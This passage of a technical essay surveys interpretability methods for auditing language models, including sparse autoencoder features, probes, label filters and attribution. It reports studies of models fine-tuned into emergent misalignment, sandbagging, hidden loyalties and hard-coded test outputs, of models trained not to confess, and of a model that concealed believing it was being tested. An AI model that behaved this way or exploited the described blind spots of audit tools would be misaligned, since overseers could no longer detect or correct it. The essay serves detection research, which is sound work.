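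The design probably also kept many surface features off the list. Both models received the same 44 prompts, so differences in prompt format could not make a feature rise. By contrast, Nayan and colleagues compared different prompts, and DeLeeuw and colleagues had no second model that differed only in its willingness to lie. The blue team in the sandbagging game had no original model to compare its suspect models with.

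Knowing the behaviour in advance may matter less than it appears to. Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the misaligned answers, and the toxic persona feature and the three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An investigator could plausibly have noticed them without knowing what to look for, but would still have needed a test for the misbehaviour to confirm that these features caused it.

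### Comparison with linear probes

If an investigator already has labelled examples of the misconduct, a linear probe takes less work than a sparse autoencoder. It combines all the entries of the activation vector and doesn't require a dictionary. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes with sparse autoencoders for detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B.

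They trained on about 4,000 requests and tested on 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The set included difficult harmless cases, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals. They had expected SAE features to do better on the new data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less able to learn accidental patterns than one that can use the full activations.

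The ordinary linear probe generalised better than the SAE features, with an AUC of 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE feature did not fit the training data well. Combinations of up to about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Some of the loss came from the SAE itself, before anyone chose features. The team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which contains everything the active features can express. The AUC of these probes was only 0.002 lower than that of probes on the original activations for familiar requests, but 0.048 lower for new ones. The SAE had therefore dropped some information about harmful intent that a better ranking of its features could not have recovered.

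This fits the idea that other features crowd out the useful ones, but it does not show that surface features were responsible. Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have missed some of the concepts involved. Accidental patterns in the data may also have features as good as those for the real signal, in which case limiting the number of features does not protect against them.

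They did find such a pattern. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests in an early version of the data seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while every harmful request was an instruction. The team removed this and other differences in format before the final comparison, and that helped the linear probe as well, since it might otherwise have learned to detect punctuation. So the result somewhat understates what the SAE contributed. (As mentioned earlier, an ordinary probe can reveal such flaws too.)

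Probes can raise false alarms too. In the sandbagging game, the red team trained some models to have harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, and these misled the blue team's deception probes. A probe's accuracy also depends on its training examples, and an investigator who doesn't yet know what the misconduct looks like has none to train it on.

Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the comparison did not test the main claims for SAEs. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not make a probe with few features generalise better than an ordinary probe. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use. One of the researchers replied that a useful SAE should capture a concept like harmful intent, and that the size of the gap suggested the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

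Both points seem right to me as far as they go, but they concern different uses.

The result is a strong reason to use a linear probe to detect a known kind of misconduct. It is much weaker evidence about whether an SAE can suggest what to look for, which is how OpenAI used one.

### From features to text

Smith and colleagues reduced their work on improving SAEs after this result and other disappointing ones on steering and on removing knowledge from models. They kept SAEs as one tool among several, mainly for exploring puzzling behaviour and faulty datasets. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the DeepMind team described a broader shift from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks towards problems whose solution would directly make AI safer.

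Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks by breaking them down into interpretable components, but now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Another is that there are a growing number of real incidents to investigate, and investigators often need to find out what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

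According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases production monitors on such tools, though the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of these tools. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder compresses an activation vector and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is text. One copy of the language model turns the vector into a description, and a second copy turns the description back into a vector. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the rebuilt vector close to the original.

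An investigator can then read a description of a particular activation without having to rank a list of features or trust separate labels. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked their findings with independent methods. AI agents given the tool also did better than agents with other tools at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

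A different approach, the "Jacobian lens", uses a fixed linear map to read concepts from a model's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

Surface content and wording still appear when the output is text. A natural language autoencoder is still trained to reconstruct activations, so much of a description may be about grammar, format and the next likely token. The training also doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. If the tool is applied to an activation from the moment an agent writes "I'm not comfortable proceeding with this", it may simply describe the sentence. An investigator would still have to rephrase the decision, or examine activations from before the agent states it, to learn whether the description refers to more than the words.

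## Filtering and grouping features by their labels

An investigator with a ranked list of SAE features can try to remove the surface features before reading it. Public dictionaries have labels for most of their features, so the easiest method is to have a language model discard the features whose labels are about commas, word endings or layout.

In SHIFT, an early version of this idea that Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, people chose which features to remove. *Follow the Features* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) describes SHIFT as a way to improve a model's performance by ablating the parts of its computation that involve irrelevant or misleading features. Because SHIFT changes the model itself, a bad choice can show up as worse performance. Removing a feature from a reading list leaves the model unchanged, so an investigator may never find out that it was the wrong feature to remove.

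### What a filter gains and loses

Suppose an investigator has 100 candidate features, of which 5 are useful, and a filter keeps 90% of the useful ones and 20% of the rest. On average, the filter keeps 4.5 useful features and 19 others, which loses half a useful feature but raises the useful share from 5% to about 19%. At 15 minutes per feature, reading the filtered list takes about 6 hours instead of 25.

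In general, if a share $\pi$ of the candidates is useful, and the filter keeps a fraction $t$ of the useful features and $u$ of the others, then

$$\text{useful share after filtering} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)u}$$

The investigator can judge how much clutter remains, but not how many useful features the filter removed. A stricter filter might keep half of the useful features and 5% of the rest. The remaining list would look better, at 34% useful instead of 19%, but the filter would have removed 2.5 useful features instead of 0.5.

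Losing a feature matters less if other features would lead to the same discovery. In OpenAI's study of misalignment, three features for sarcasm rose alongside the toxic persona feature, so an investigator who lost any one of these features would still have had clues. If the first filter's errors were independent, it would lose at least one of the five useful features 41% of the time, but all five only once in 100,000 cases.

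However, label-based filters make correlated errors, because a rule against grammar features removes all of them at once. If a model's refusals depend partly on grammatical mood, the rule also removes that part of the explanation.

### What the filters discard

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a two-stage filter into an SAE tool for automated audits. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. The tool runs a model on 50 fixed prompts about hidden goals, such as "What question are you hoping I never ask?" At each token, it takes the 50 strongest features from an SAE made by Goodfire.

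In the first stage, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, reads the labels and keeps those about a specific meaning, intention or topic. Its instructions are to exclude a feature when in doubt. In the second stage, it scores from 0 to 1 how well the remaining features at each token position fit a single specific theme, and the tool drops every position that scores below 0.4. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this threshold after trying eleven values on 12 of the models. Lower values let through too much noise, and higher ones discarded too many positions.

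The second stage keeps or drops each token position based on its feature labels as a group. If six features at a token concern government regulation and a seventh has an unrelated label, the position still passes. But a single relevant feature among unrelated ones will probably be dropped with the rest of its position.

Both stages remove much more than syntax features. The first also excludes features about jailbreaks, programming terminology in general, and generic AI behaviour, such as an assistant explaining its limitations. The second rejects features about a model's identity, capabilities or style of communication. Two of the 14 hidden behaviours are self-promotion and becoming much more peppy as a conversation goes on, so these stages might remove a feature that described either of them directly.

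In the sandbagging game, where Taylor and colleagues also used a Goodfire SAE, the filter would probably have removed the misleading feature about refusing unethical requests and so prevented a false alarm. It would probably also have removed the feature for acknowledging potentially incorrect information.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a more lenient filter for a different task. They run a collection of texts through Llama 3.3 70B, record which features fire, and look for pairs of features that occur together unexpectedly often. About 61,500 features have labels, which makes almost 1.9 billion possible pairs. To reduce the number, they have a language model judge whether each label is related to a specific concept, topic, object or style (yes) or concerns only "generic formatting, grammar, words or sentence scaffolding" common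 to most writing (no).

Features for style can therefore pass, and investigators sometimes need to find style. In the fine-tuning data for the open model Tulu-3, Jiang and colleagues found that features for mathematics, lists and the typesetting language LaTeX in the prompts tended to occur with features for "hope" in the responses. The cause was a stock phrase, "I hope it is correct", in answers to mathematics problems. Tulu-3 had learned the phrase and also used it on some programming problems, especially ones with several parts and a named or unnamed character. A filter as strict as the one in AuditBench might have removed the list, LaTeX and "hope" features before anyone could notice the pattern.

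The two filters also differ from the test in *Beyond Token Scale* in what they count as form. Wang and colleagues treat names as surface rules, while Sheshadri and colleagues tell their filter to keep countries, organisations and people. Keeping names makes sense in an audit that might involve a secret loyalty to a country.

A third approach keeps only features that look relevant to safety. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, applied it to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They had pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen as better and one rejected, mostly on grounds of safety. For each of 16,384 features, they added up its activity over the chosen answers ($h_i^+$) and over the rejected ones ($h_i^-$), using only the last token of each sentence, and computed

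$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the safety relevance of the features with the largest positive or negative scores, on a scale from 1 to 5. Only the 32 features rated 5 were kept.

These 32 features carry information about safety. Shi and colleagues used them to find the training pairs that most strongly favoured safe answers, then swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a small share of those pairs. Reward models trained on the altered data became much worse at judging safety but hardly any worse at judging ordinary chat. The comparison methods picked pairs at random or by the reward model's own scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much GPT-4o's ratings added to the ranking by $s_i$.

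SAFER's top-ranked feature also shows that knowing a feature is relevant to safety isn't enough to interpret it. GPT-4o described the feature as content that engages in or promotes harm, but its score was +0.59, so it was more active in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. Perhaps safe answers often name the harm they refuse to help with. An investigator who read only the description would probably have guessed the opposite sign. SAFER avoids this mistake by taking each feature's sign from its activity.

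### How auditing agents did with filtered features

In AuditBench, the investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

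With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The SAE tool helped little on any type of model. The best tools used another language model to write many test prompts at once and returned the audited model's responses, without reading activations. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs with the tool that had the audited model continue raw text outside the chat format, 53.2% with the one that had it write the user's messages, and 51.6% with the one that forced the opening words of its answers.

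In the SAE tool's best published case, the model's hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 using the SAE tool. The filtered list included features about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But with several other tools, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs. The model was also one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools, so the result may somewhat overstate how well the SAE tool works.

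In another model, which hard-codes the expected outputs of tests it can't pass honestly, the filter kept a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and programming and did not test for hard-coding. The list included a relevant feature this time, but the agent didn't form the right hypothesis from it. A more capable agent might have done better.

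These results are little evidence about the effect of filtering, because the agent did not receive unfiltered features in any of the 13 conditions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that raw output from tools of this kind is too long and noisy for agents to use, so removing the filter would probably have made the results worse. The fixed prompts were another limitation, because the agent could not run the SAE on a text of its choice. A behaviour that appears only in particular situations may not show up in answers to questions like "What is your goal?"

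### When the labels are wrong

Filtering and grouping features by their labels assumes that each label describes what its feature responds to. *Follow the Features* shows how little evidence there can be for that. Swift and Psounis wanted to choose 100 good examples from a large dataset for instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions). They ranked the features of an SAE for Gemma 3 12B by average activity, adjusted for how steady that activity was, and picked examples in which the top-ranked features were strongly active.

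The same four features ranked highest in two different datasets. Neuronpedia labels three of them "possessive 's", "numbers after quotes" and "quotation marks followed by numbers", and the fourth has no label. The site had a record of the activating texts only for "numbers after quotes", so nobody could check the other two labels. The "numbers after quotes" feature was most active on spaces before numbers and on the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's", which doesn't quite match its label.

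Any of the syntax filters would probably discard all four features. That may well be right, since ranking by average activity favours frequent features, many of which track form. But an investigator who discards them is relying on labels that nobody can verify. The features may also have been useful, since Qwen 3 8B scored 13.7% on a test of instruction following after training on the 100 examples they helped to select, compared with 12.0% after training on 100 random examples.

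Inaccurate labels can undo much of a filter's benefit. In the check of 200 features by Meng and colleagues, about half of the features with a coherent pattern had an inaccurate label. Suppose the same is true of the five useful features in the earlier example, and that an inaccurate label gets through the filter only as often as an irrelevant one. The filter then keeps

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$$

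of the useful features instead of 0.9. On average, 2.75 of the five remain, and the useful share is about 13% instead of 19%. This is a pessimistic case, because an inaccurate label can still sound interesting enough to pass.

Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features in the Goodfire SAE. They suggest that the others may be missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features. The first stage of the AuditBench filter excludes features without a meaningful description, so if they are right, some of the features most relevant to an audit were never available to the agent.

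Labels can also make a feature sound more abstract than it is. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic script. Features whose labels describe a meaning missed that meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English. They missed it more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script, although a fixed rule converts one into the other. The labels didn't show this, so such a feature would pass a filter for concepts even though it depends partly on the form of the text.

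Wording features pass for a similar reason. A filter that uses only labels will keep "declining a task", because it names a behaviour, and "deception and betrayal", because it sounds highly relevant to an audit. The labels don't show whether the first feature fires only on a particular phrase, or whether the second stays inactive when a model lies. Filtering by label therefore helps with surface features but does little about wording features.

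Relabelling features using the data under investigation helps with some of these errors. Jiang and colleagues relabel the 200 features that differ most between two datasets, using ten documents in which each feature fires and ten in which it doesn't. One feature was originally labelled "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena". When they relabelled it using chatbots' role-play answers, the new label described giving agency to lifeless objects and settings. They then had a language model check 185 role-play prompts directly, and found that newer OpenAI models did personify objects more.

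An investigator can also skip the label and have the judge read the passages directly, as Wang and colleagues do in their test for high-level features. Ten passages of 128 tokens are about as much text as Paulo and colleagues used to write each label, so at their rate a short list of 1,000 candidates would cost about 20 cents.

Language models seem to be reasonably good at this kind of judgement. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o and human raters score 500 random features for safety relevance, based on passages that activated them. Their scores were identical for more than 80% of the features and never differed by more than two points. But both kinds of rater saw the same passages, all of which activated the feature, so they could make the same mistake. For example, both could rate a feature as relevant to deception when it fires on accusations of lying and not on lies. Ranking features by their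 effect on the output avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on labels or on anyone's reading of examples.

### Grouping features into hypotheses

A feature's label may be accurate but too narrow to be interesting. If an agent uses words like "alliance" more often in its messages as training goes on, that shows a change in its vocabulary but perhaps not in its strategy. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to address this by combining features in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

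They studied training runs in which Qwen3-235B learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often break them. The record of one game is about 50,000 tokens long. They ran the records through a second model, Gemma 3 27B, and used an SAE for Gemma to find which features became more or less active on the agent's own words as training progressed. This SAE came from the same layer and collection as the one in which Meng and colleagues found mostly incoherent features.

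Meta-Autointerp is a method for grouping features. A language model first gives each candidate feature an ordinary label and rates from 1 to 5 how interesting it is for understanding the agent. The method drops features rated below 3. The language model then groups features that fire in similar contexts and seem to capture similar behaviour. Each group becomes a hypothesis about training, for example that the agent increasingly adopts the persona of Napoleon.

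To test the hypotheses, Yan and colleagues showed three language models two excerpts of 250 tokens, one from early in training and one from late. The models had to identify which was which, first without a hypothesis and then with one. Accuracy rose significantly for 26 of 29 grouped hypotheses (90%), 9 of 20 hypotheses from single features (45%) and 3 of 14 that a language model had produced by summarising the games (21%).

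The gap between 90% and 45% is too large to be due to chance, but some of it may come from selection rather than grouping. The grouped features had passed the filter for interest, while the single ones seem to be a random sample from a list of 200.

The test was also fairly easy to pass, because one excerpt in each pair came from a passage where the relevant features had fired and the other was random. A model given the hypothesis that the agent says "Wait—" more often late in training only has to look for that word. If both excerpts were random, many pairs would not contain the pattern, and the hypothesis would help less.

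The hypotheses were less useful to people. Three experts on Diplomacy-playing language models rated the groups as clearer and more helpful than single features. But in a second study, Yan and colleagues found that only some of the hypotheses from the SAE helped people with a task. Others that had seemed interesting and helpful were "worse than useless", as were most of the hypotheses from the summaries. An investigator who picks hypotheses because they sound plausible may therefore do worse than one who has none.

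### Grouping by direction instead of label

Meta-Autointerp uses labels to filter the features and then to group them. Features can also be grouped using only their directions in the SAE's decoder. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters of the SAE Decoder*, by Team Steer, applies this approach to SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. It uses *HDBSCAN*, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points and sets the remaining points aside as noise. Two features end up in the same cluster if their directions, and those of their neighbours, are similar enough.

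One cluster in GPT-2 Small shows how grouping features can correct for poor labels. Most of its eleven features are about cooking, such as adding olive oil or baking something for a certain time. But two have labels about punctuation or special characters, and another has a label about numerical values. A filter that removes syntax features would discard these three. Their place in the cluster suggests that they respond to punctuation and numbers in recipes, a context the labels omit.

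However, the method leaves most features ungrouped. It classified more than 90% of the features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B as noise, and even in the best layer of GPT-2 Small it placed only about 35% in clusters. The noise group isn't a useful list of features to discard either. The team had hoped it would collect dead features and those for the start and end of a text, but the algorithm assigned features to it far too readily.

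Many of the clusters it did find group features by shared vocabulary. One contains 17 features for compass directions, several of them for forms of the same word. Another contains five features for "side", though some of their labels mention aspects of an argument or dominance in a competition. A reader who saw these labels separately could take them for five different concepts. The cluster makes it easier to notice that the features respond to one word, so decoder clustering may be better at exposing surface features than at finding behaviour.

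### Whether a group shows more than shared vocabulary

In the Diplomacy study, the grouped hypothesis that most affected the language models' accuracy was that the agent corrects itself mid-thought, typically signalled by "Wait—". The agent may have learned to reconsider its plans, or only to write "Wait—". Ma and colleagues found that many supposed reasoning features fire when someone inserts such words into ordinary text, so a group of these features could also be responding to wording rather than reasoning.

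Combining features helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of $n$ features measures the behaviour with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two features have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of their average then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With ten features and independent errors, the typical error is 32% of a single feature's. If the errors are correlated with $\rho = 0.5$, it is 74%, and adding more features can't bring it below 71%. Features for "wait", "actually" and "hold on" probably fire in many of the same misleading places, such as an agent's habitual opening. Adding a feature for a changed order in the game would help more than adding another ten for interjections.

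A search for features about behaviour can easily return features about vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues wanted to sort 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems by their reasoning, so they kept the 500 features whose labels were most similar to "step by step reasoning". Solutions in one of the resulting groups used words like "First" and "Then", those in another used "so" and "since", and those in a third calculated directly. The groups do differ in how they present their reasoning, but this doesn't show that the models which wrote the solutions solved the problems differently.

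The Diplomacy study is also limited because its features come from Gemma, while the agent was Qwen. Gemma's activations can reflect only what Qwen's words convey. This is enough for some hypotheses, such as those about switching languages or asking questions, but the features can't reveal a plan that the agent never wrote down.

When Yan and colleagues added selected hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained agent, its score rose by 14.2%, so at least some of the hypotheses must have been good advice. This is the strongest evidence that the groups capture more than vocabulary. But an agent can follow the advice to "ask questions to gather intelligence" even if the features behind it respond only to question marks.

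A more direct check is possible in Diplomacy, because the game records every order as well as every message. One hypothesis was that the agent increasingly proposes to divide the map into "your area" and "my area". An investigator could compare how active the group of features behind this hypothesis is with how often the agent then invades the other player's area. If the group becomes more active while the invasions continue as before, it reflects how the agent negotiates. If higher activity predicts fewer invasions, even after someone rephrases the messages without the stock expressions, the group tracks something closer to a propensity.

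## Ranking features by their effect on behaviour

The features whose activity differs most between good and bad behaviour may have no influence on either. In the cheating example, a feature for test files could be very active whenever the model hard-codes an expected output, because those tasks come with test files. Subtracting it might leave the cheating unchanged. To find causes, an investigator can instead estimate how much each feature raised the probability of the behaviour and rank features by that estimate, which requires no labels.

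### When activity and effect come apart

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two components of the activations always have the same value, but the model's output depends only on the second. Both correlate equally with the output, yet changing only the first has no effect on it. Running the model on more ordinary text would not distinguish them, because they never vary separately.

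The same problem arises more generally. Let $F$ be the output as a function of the activations, let $x_1$ be the activations on one observed prompt, and let $\zeta$ be a direction in which the observed activations never differ. Then the function

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top(x - x_1)$$

equals $F$ on every observed prompt but responds differently to steering along $\zeta$. No statistic based only on observed activations and outputs can tell which function the model computes. The gradient can, because it comes from the model's own computation.

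Guo and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 2 9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, even though this changed the activations only a quarter as much. They chose this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how often a lower-ranked feature has the larger effect.

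*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* compares models fine-tuned on harmful advice with models fine-tuned on good advice. Of the 200 features with the largest increases in activity, most related to conversation structure, particular tokens or other matters unrelated to misalignment. The researchers used feature labels to pick 126 candidates across four models, and 25 of these caused misalignment when added. A feature's rank by activity did not correlate with its effect.

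The labels were more informative than the ranks about which features caused misalignment. In three of the models, the researchers also steered with random features from the same top 200. Even at the best steering strength, these produced an average misalignment rate of at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features picked by label. Filtering by label can therefore raise the share of features in a list that cause misalignment, even though most of the chosen features still had no effect.

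Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compared ways of choosing features. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on bad financial advice while penalising 20 chosen features for moving in the direction associated with misalignment. Penalising features chosen by steering reduced misalignment a lot. Penalising the 20 features whose activity had changed most reduced it much less, and penalising 20 random features did not reduce it.

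### The attribution difference

Dupre la Tour and Mossing start from mean ablation. Let $a_t$ be the activation vector at token $t$ of a prompt, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$ (with length 1), and $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts. Let $L$ be the log-loss on a completion $C$ that shows the behaviour, so that $L$ is low when the model makes $C$ likely. Replacing the component along $d_i$ with its average changes the loss by

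$$\Delta_{i,t} = L\big(a_t + [(\bar a - a_t)\cdot d_i]\,d_i\big) - L(a_t)$$

A positive value means the component made the completion more likely. Computing it exactly requires a separate run of the model for each feature on each completion. For 2 million features and 70 completions, that is 140 million runs, even if each run ablates a feature at every token at once.

A first-order approximation avoids this cost. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a_t$. Ablation moves the component by $(\bar a - a_t)\cdot d_i$, and the loss changes by about $g_t \cdot d_i$ for each unit of movement, so

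$$\Delta_{i,t} \approx -(g_t \cdot d_i)\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big) = \delta_{i,t}$$

One backward pass gives the gradient at every token, from which the scores of all the features follow by multiplication. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average $\delta_{i,t}$ over the prompt's tokens. They then do the same for a completion $C'$ of the same prompt without the behaviour, and subtract. The activations on the prompt are the same in both cases, so only the gradients differ. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, the attribution difference is

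$$A_i = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big((g_t^{C} - g_t^{C'})\cdot d_i\big)\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Subtracting removes the effect of features that favour both completions equally, such as one that makes the model answer in English. Averaging over many pairs then reduces the influence of any one prompt.

Suppose that $C$ hard-codes a test's expected output and $C'$ solves the task honestly. One invented feature responds to test files and another to opportunities for a shortcut. For simplicity, their values are the same at every token of the prompt:

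| | Test files | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Component on this prompt | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| Average component | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Excess over the average | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient for hard-coding | −0.02 | −1.0 |
| Gradient for the honest solution | −0.01 | +0.6 |
| Attribution for hard-coding | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Attribution for the honest solution | 0.08 | −0.30 |
| **Attribution difference** | **0.08** | **0.80** |

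The test-file feature has 16 times the excess activity of the shortcut feature, but the shortcut feature ranks first by attribution difference, with ten times the score. Ablating the shortcut feature at one token would reduce the odds of hard-coding relative to the honest solution by a factor of about $e^{0.8}$, or 2.2.

The gradient alone finds features that could make a completion more likely, including ones not active on the prompt. Attribution also requires the component to differ from its average, so it estimates which features did make the completion more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore recommend using completions that the model wrote itself.

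The formula ignores the SAE's encoder and uses the component along $d_i$ instead of the feature's strength in the sparse code. A feature that narrowly missed inclusion in the sparse code can therefore still rank high. However, features with similar directions share part of each other's score, and a concept that the dictionary never learned has no feature to rank.

### Two tests of the ranking

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the method to two misbehaving models. Fine-tuning on inaccurate health information had made one broadly misaligned, and they collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers from it. The other sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, and they collected 148 pairs from it. For each model, they listed the 100 features with the largest attribution difference. They also listed the 100 features whose activity differed most between that model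 and a well-behaved one.

They then used steering as a separate check, subtracting each feature in the misbehaving model and adding it in the well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the new answers. In both cases, the attribution list had more features that could reduce or cause the misbehaviour, and the average effect was larger.

Gradients may not explain the whole advantage of the attribution ranking. It compared good and bad answers from one model, while the activity ranking compared two models, and the closer comparison could itself have helped. But when Guo and colleagues used the same prompts for every method, the features selected by attribution still had larger effects when ablated on new prompts than those selected by correlation, in every combination of model and task. Their tasks were simple, such as naming capitals and adding numbers, so the result may not carry over to misconduct.

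Attribution also has the practical advantage of needing only one model. The blue team in the sandbagging game had no original model to compare against, but could have computed attributions if it had been able to collect suitable pairs of answers.

### The "provocative" feature

The same feature had the largest attribution difference in both case studies. It was also the strongest of all the features tested at causing either kind of misbehaviour. Adding it to the well-behaved models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. (These are presumably percentage points, since the well-behaved model in the health study had shown no misalignment.)

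Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. The tokens closest to its direction include "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable", "utterly" and "evil". According to GPT-5, the texts that activate it most are long political arguments and emotionally charged commentary, and steering with it produces provocative, aggressive and incendiary answers, often with violent or extreme rhetoric.

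All of this is consistent with the feature representing a style. A grader looking for malicious answers would probably mark violent rhetoric as misaligned, regardless of how the model would act when faced with a real decision. Style may also explain the link with undesirable validation. A model that exaggerates everything could use words such as "utterly" and "embrace" in both furious replies and wildly supportive ones.

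A tendency to answer provocatively across many situations is still a propensity, and for some users a harmful one. The feature's score comes from the prompt, so it can't just be a reaction to angry words the model has already written. But the evidence doesn't show a propensity to cause harm by other means. An investigator could test for this by adding the feature while an agent handles files or money and counting only the agent's harmful actions.

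### How wording can still affect the score

The method uses activations on the prompt, so it misses features that are active only in the answer. For example, it would miss a "declining a task" feature that fires only on "I'm not comfortable proceeding with this", unless the prompt contained similar words.

The gradient gives less protection. The paired answers differ in wording as well as conduct, and the gradient depends on every token in them. Suppose a bad answer has 200 tokens, and only one of them determines whether an agent deletes some records. A feature that doubles the probability of that token raises the log-probability of the answer by $\ln 2$, about 0.7. A feature for an angry tone that makes each of the 200 tokens 1% more likely raises it by $200 \ln 1.01$, about 2.0. The tone feature would rank higher without affecting whether the agent deletes the records.

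*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows how a feature can have a strong effect and still be about a word. The paper distinguishes input features, which reflect the tokens that activate them, from output features, which promote particular tokens. In an SAE for Gemma 2, one input feature fires on "primary". Adding it at moderate strength had no visible effect on the topic, and adding more made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". An output feature for "hair" made the model continue "She saw a" by describing a girl whose hair was a mess. Ranking by effect would probably remove the "primary" feature but keep the "hair" feature.

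Arad and colleagues score each feature by how strongly it promotes its own words when added after a neutral opening, "In my experience,". Keeping only high-scoring features made SAE steering two to three times as effective on a standard benchmark. The benchmark task is to produce text about a given concept, so promoting the right words helps. In a safety investigation, however, a high score could be a warning that a feature works through vocabulary. Features in the middle layers tended to score low both as input features and as output features, so investigators may learn little from this kind of score about the abstract features they look for there.

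The investigator can also reduce the problem by choosing pairs of answers that match in tone, which would remove much of the tone feature's advantage. Computing the gradient only on the decision would be better still, for example by comparing the command that deletes the records with the command that closes the database. The feature's effect on the agent's explanation would then not count towards its ranking.

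### Steering on multiple-choice questions

In *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) tested features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. They used single-letter answers, which leave no room for tone. They averaged the fine-tuned model's activations at the last token before its answer, subtracted the original model's average, and kept the 200 features whose directions best matched the difference.

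They then steered with each feature on 32 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. One question asks whether to keep or return the $500 in a lost wallet. A feature's score was the largest change it could cause in the probability of the misaligned letter while the valid letters together kept at least half of the probability.

This test takes much less work than grading written answers, but Arditi and Chen point out that a feature simply favouring the letter "A" would score well without having anything to do with misalignment. Asking every question with the options in both orders would cancel most of that effect. Even then, the test would not show what the model does as an agent, because choosing "keep the cash" is only a statement about conduct.

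Arditi and Chen used these scores, labels and their own reading of examples to choose ten features for each model. Ablating all ten together significantly reduced the share of misaligned written answers while the text stayed coherent. Some misalignment remained, so other features or directions must also contribute.

The chosen features had also become more active in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice. In Llama, this increase was large enough to surprise the researchers, although it was larger after fine-tuning on bad advice. An investigator who saw only the increase could have suspected a harmless model. Repeating the fine-tuning would not have removed this risk. Three Llama runs with different random seeds shared 145 of their top 200 features, but a feature can become more active in every run without affecting the model's behaviour.

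### Features that fall

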